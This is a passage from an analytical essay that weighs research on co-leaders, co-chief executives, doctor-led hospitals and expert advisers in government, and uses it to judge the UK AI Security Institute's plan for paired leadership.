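All but one of the leaders still supported the arrangement at the second interview. The exception was a doctor who thought it was not equal enough. The doctors spent 70% of their time treating patients, while the managers could spend all of theirs managing. AISI has had similar imbalances, since Gal kept his post at Oxford and Leung had a second job in Downing Street.

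The study relied on what the leaders said about themselves, and its sample of six pairs was small. It had no comparison group of units with a single leader. One of the researchers had also designed and taught the pairs' training programme, which Döös and colleagues acknowledge may have made the pairs collaborate more.

Having more leaders can also leave gaps where nobody leads, which Gibeau (2024), in *From hierarchical to matrix structure*, calls "leadership voids". She thinks they are particularly likely when leaders are changing, when they are still negotiating their roles, or when one intrudes on the other's work or shuts the other out.

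### Companies with two chief executives

The best-known statistical result on paired leaders comes from *Who's in charge here?* (Krause, Priem and Love, 2015), which examined 71 pairs of co-chief executives at publicly traded American companies. Companies did better as the gap in power between the two executives grew, but once the gap was very large, widening it further was associated with worse performance.

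Krause and his coauthors measured power by each person's salary, years at the company, shareholding and whether they chaired the board. They measured success by return on equity, which is profit as a share of the money shareholders have in the company. strategy+business' *Who's the Boss?* adds that they took account of debt, number of employees, acquisitions, the board's independence, how long the two had served together and the difference in their ages. It reports slightly negative returns for pairs with equal power and an estimated peak of about 243% over ten years for unequal pairs. The second figure is so high that I trust the shape of the relationship between power differences and returns more than its estimated size.

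One possible explanation is that powerful people find it hard to share decisions. In negotiation research described by Fortune (2020), Zhao and Lindred Greer found that groups of powerful people can perform worse because each person fears losing influence and tries to strike first.

But causation could also run the other way. If a company is doing well, its board may reward the founder with more shares and a higher salary, which would widen the power gap after the success. The controls that strategy+business lists would not rule this out. In *A Reconsideration of Corporate Monarchy*, Hübner and Gausling also object to Krause and his coauthors' measure of power, which comes from a 1992 model. They argue that influence depends on relationships as well as on salary and shares. But they openly favour sharing power, so they had a reason to look hard for faults in this study.

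Hübner and Gausling's review covers three other studies, which they consider more favourable to co-chief executives:

- Dennis, Ramsey and Turner looked at 68 firms between 1993 and 2005. A firm's share price rose slightly when it announced a second chief executive, but few of their other results were significant.
- Arena, Ferris and Unlu looked at 111 firms between 1998 and 2008. Investors valued firms with two chief executives more highly relative to their assets, and the pairs lasted about 4.5 years on average, much like single chief executives.
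- Hasija and colleagues compared 55 firms that had two chief executives with 55 similar firms that had one. The firms with two did better on measures of social responsibility, such as their treatment of employees and the environment.

The American Association for Physician Leadership has published a similar analysis of 87 public companies. When the companies had co-chief executives, their shareholders earned an average of 9.5% a year, against 6.9% for the relevant market indexes. This comparison can't show what the same companies would have earned under one chief executive. Companies may choose two leaders when they have two unusually good candidates or have just merged with a strong competitor.

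Krause's study doesn't really conflict with the rest of this literature, though Hübner and Gausling treat it as the exception. Krause and his coauthors compared pairs with other pairs, while most other researchers compared pairs with single leaders. Two chief executives could be better than one on average and still do best when one of them has somewhat more power. Individual examples can't settle whether two are better than one. INSEAD Knowledge's *Room for Two at the Top* names Netflix and Spotify among the companies that have adopted the arrangement, and Airbus and Deutsche Bank among those where it went wrong.

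It is hard to say where AISI's planned pair would fall on Krause's scale, which counts both pay and length of service as power. The Chief Research Officer would have been paid far more, but the Director would probably have served longer. Neither could own shares in AISI, and somebody else chaired it. The two would probably have scored as fairly equal, and in the company data only a very large gap in power was worse. But salary is a poor measure of power in a government body, where a well-paid scientist may not have the authority to sign a contract.

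### Hospitals run by doctors

An organisation can also combine expertise and management by putting an expert in sole charge. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, tested this with the 100 highest-ranked American hospitals for each of cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease. She compared hospitals whose chief executives had trained as doctors with the rest, using their scores in a ranking by the magazine *US News and World Report*.

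Hospitals led by doctors scored eight to nine points higher on a scale of 100 than hospitals led by other managers, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. In cancer, for example, hospitals led by doctors averaged 31.6 points and the others averaged 23.6. Doctors led 51 of the 100 cancer hospitals, although they led fewer than 4% of all American hospitals.

Goodall was careful not to claim that the doctors caused the higher scores. The best hospitals may look for doctors as leaders, and the most ambitious doctors may want to lead them. The ranking also relies partly on a survey of doctors about hospitals' reputations, which could favour hospitals run by well-known colleagues. She found that the number of beds did not explain the result, but she had few other controls.

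A larger study weakens the case further. *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals With Physician vs Nonphysician Chief Executive Officers* (See et al., 2022) started with 6,162 American hospitals, about 1,800 of which had the necessary ratings. It used patients' opinions and independent safety grades instead of a magazine ranking. Patients at first seemed more willing to recommend hospitals led by doctors, but after adjusting for differences such as ownership, size and region, the researchers found no statistically significant advantage on any of the four measures.

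That does not prove a leader's background makes no difference. The adjusted odds of a better rating for patients' willingness to recommend a hospital were 1.38 times as high when the chief executive was a doctor, but the margin of error was 0.98 to 1.93, so the true effect could be nothing or quite large. See and colleagues also didn't know how long each chief executive had been in the job, so some may have been getting credit or blame for a predecessor's work.

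The most recent review, *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* (Mohmad, Lee and Bakit, 2024), found eight studies that compared the two kinds of leader. Four favoured doctors, one favoured other managers, two had mixed results and one showed no difference. All eight compared hospitals at a single point in time, so none tracked what happened after a doctor took over. The study that favoured other managers isn't very informative, because it ranked hospitals by their presence on the web.

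One of the studies in that review linked medical leaders to poorer finances. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, an earlier review by Sarto and Veronesi, cites research suggesting that doctors without management training may be worse at handling money, although nearly all the studies it covered linked doctors in leadership to better care.

These studies compare single leaders, so they can't show whether AISI needs two. If anything, they support having a scientist with management training as the only head. In Goodall's theory of expert leadership, as Mohmad and colleagues describe it, a leader needs knowledge of the organisation's core work, experience in its industry and the ability to lead. An AI researcher who had never managed a budget would have only the first two.

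### Experts and administrators in government

The British civil service has argued about the same problem since at least 1968, when Lord Fulton's committee reported on how the service worked. The committee complained that generalists, who moved between subjects, held most of the power, while scientists and engineers often lacked the authority they should have had.

Fulton's committee also disliked having specialists and administrators share responsibility for the same work through separate chains of command. It thought this slowed decisions and left nobody clearly responsible for the whole task. It preferred a single team under one head, who could be a specialist. On this view, AISI's plan for equal co-leaders would have given scientists the authority Fulton wanted for them but repeated the structure he criticised. However, the committee based its judgement on an inquiry and had not compared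 the results of different structures.

Most British departments now have a chief scientific adviser, often a professor on a fixed term. The adviser can question the evidence for a policy and brief ministers, but the permanent secretary runs the department. This is a little like the "professional consulting" pairs in Quebec, except that a good adviser gives advice without being asked. The arrangement avoids a contest between equals, but it also lets officials disregard the adviser. AISI's Chief Research Officer would have had much more power than these advisers.

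The Vaccine Taskforce was the model for AISI's predecessor. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in new medicines, chaired it for about seven months in 2020 and reported to the Prime Minister. Nick Elliott, who had worked on defence procurement, was its director general. Britain began vaccinating people that December, and in 2021 two House of Commons committees praised the programme.

The taskforce's success doesn't establish that an outside expert and an experienced official make a good pair, because it had other advantages. It had a great deal of money, a public emergency that made other departments cooperate, and promising vaccines that scientists had begun to develop before it existed. Its aim was also unusually clear, and Bingham and Elliott could measure progress by the number of doses they had bought. AISI's leaders have no comparable measure, because they can't count the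 disasters they have prevented.

*Are Doctors Better Health Ministers?*, by Pilny and Roesel, offers some statistical evidence about experts in government, though it concerns ministers. It compares German state health ministers who had trained as doctors with those who had not, from 1955 to 2017. Under the doctors, hospitals gained capacity, capital and funding from public health insurance, and hired more physicians. States that already wanted bigger hospitals might have been more likely to appoint doctors, so the ministers may not have caused all of these changes. Still, Pilny and Roesel point out that experts can favour their own profession. In an AI institute, a powerful technical chief might hire more researchers when the institute needed more security staff.

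### What this predicts for the AI institutes

If AISI's leaders behave like the Swedish pairs, they will share more work over time, whatever their job descriptions say. AISI's history fits this so far. Leung, a technical chief, helped to devise a recruitment process, and Burnikell, a civil servant, set research strategy. But AISI is young, and people in young organisations often do several jobs anyway. A better test would be to compare what two new leaders did in their first month with what they did a year later. AISI could do this from their diaries, but outsiders would see only who signed letters and spoke to journalists.

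The duties listed in both descriptions in June 2026, such as dealing with AI companies, should cause trouble only when one leader acts without telling the other first. A Chief Research Officer could share the work by asking the Director to join a call with a developer, whereas calling alone and telling the Director afterwards would be the kind of behaviour that annoyed the Swedish leaders most.

Krause's result suggests that AISI would do better if one leader had somewhat more power than the other. This is much harder to test because an AI institute has no return on equity, and the number of reports it publishes is a poor substitute, since one good test may be worth more than ten routine ones. Comparing Britain with the United States would not help much either, because the American directors' departures in 2026 seem to have had little to do with how they shared work with scientists. AISI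 could instead record how long it takes to decide how to respond to a dangerous result, and see whether this changes when a new pair takes over.

None of these researchers seems to have counted how often pairs took disputes to a common superior. Döös and colleagues note that equal leaders cannot use hierarchy to settle a disagreement, and the pairs they studied mostly talked until they agreed. I therefore expect a good pair at AISI to go to the Cabinet Office rarely, and mostly in its first few months. If a pair never went, the two might trust each other, or one might always give in. Only the officials above them would know how often it happened, and they have published nothing about it.

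Gibeau's warning about leadership voids is the easiest prediction to check. The failed cyber test of July 2026 fits the warning because AISI's leadership was changing at the time, but companies with stable leadership had similar failures.

The comparison with hospitals also has limits. A doctor and an administrator can normally look at the same budget and waiting list. At AISI, one leader might have security clearance while the other was still waiting for it, so the two could disagree about a test because only one had seen the intelligence behind it, and they could not resolve this through informal conversation.

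Because AISI depends on AI companies' cooperation, a technical chief whom the companies trust could have more influence than a higher-ranking director, but would lose it if the companies stopped cooperating. The measures of power gaps used in the company studies would not capture this influence.

Short tenures may be the most serious difference. The Swedish researchers followed their pairs until most had led together for more than two years, and the co-chief executives in Arena's study lasted about 4.5 years on average. Ilott and Irving had only 16 or 17 months together. If a Chief Research Officer had stayed for only the year AISI asked for, the partnership would have ended at about the time the Swedish researchers held their first interviews.
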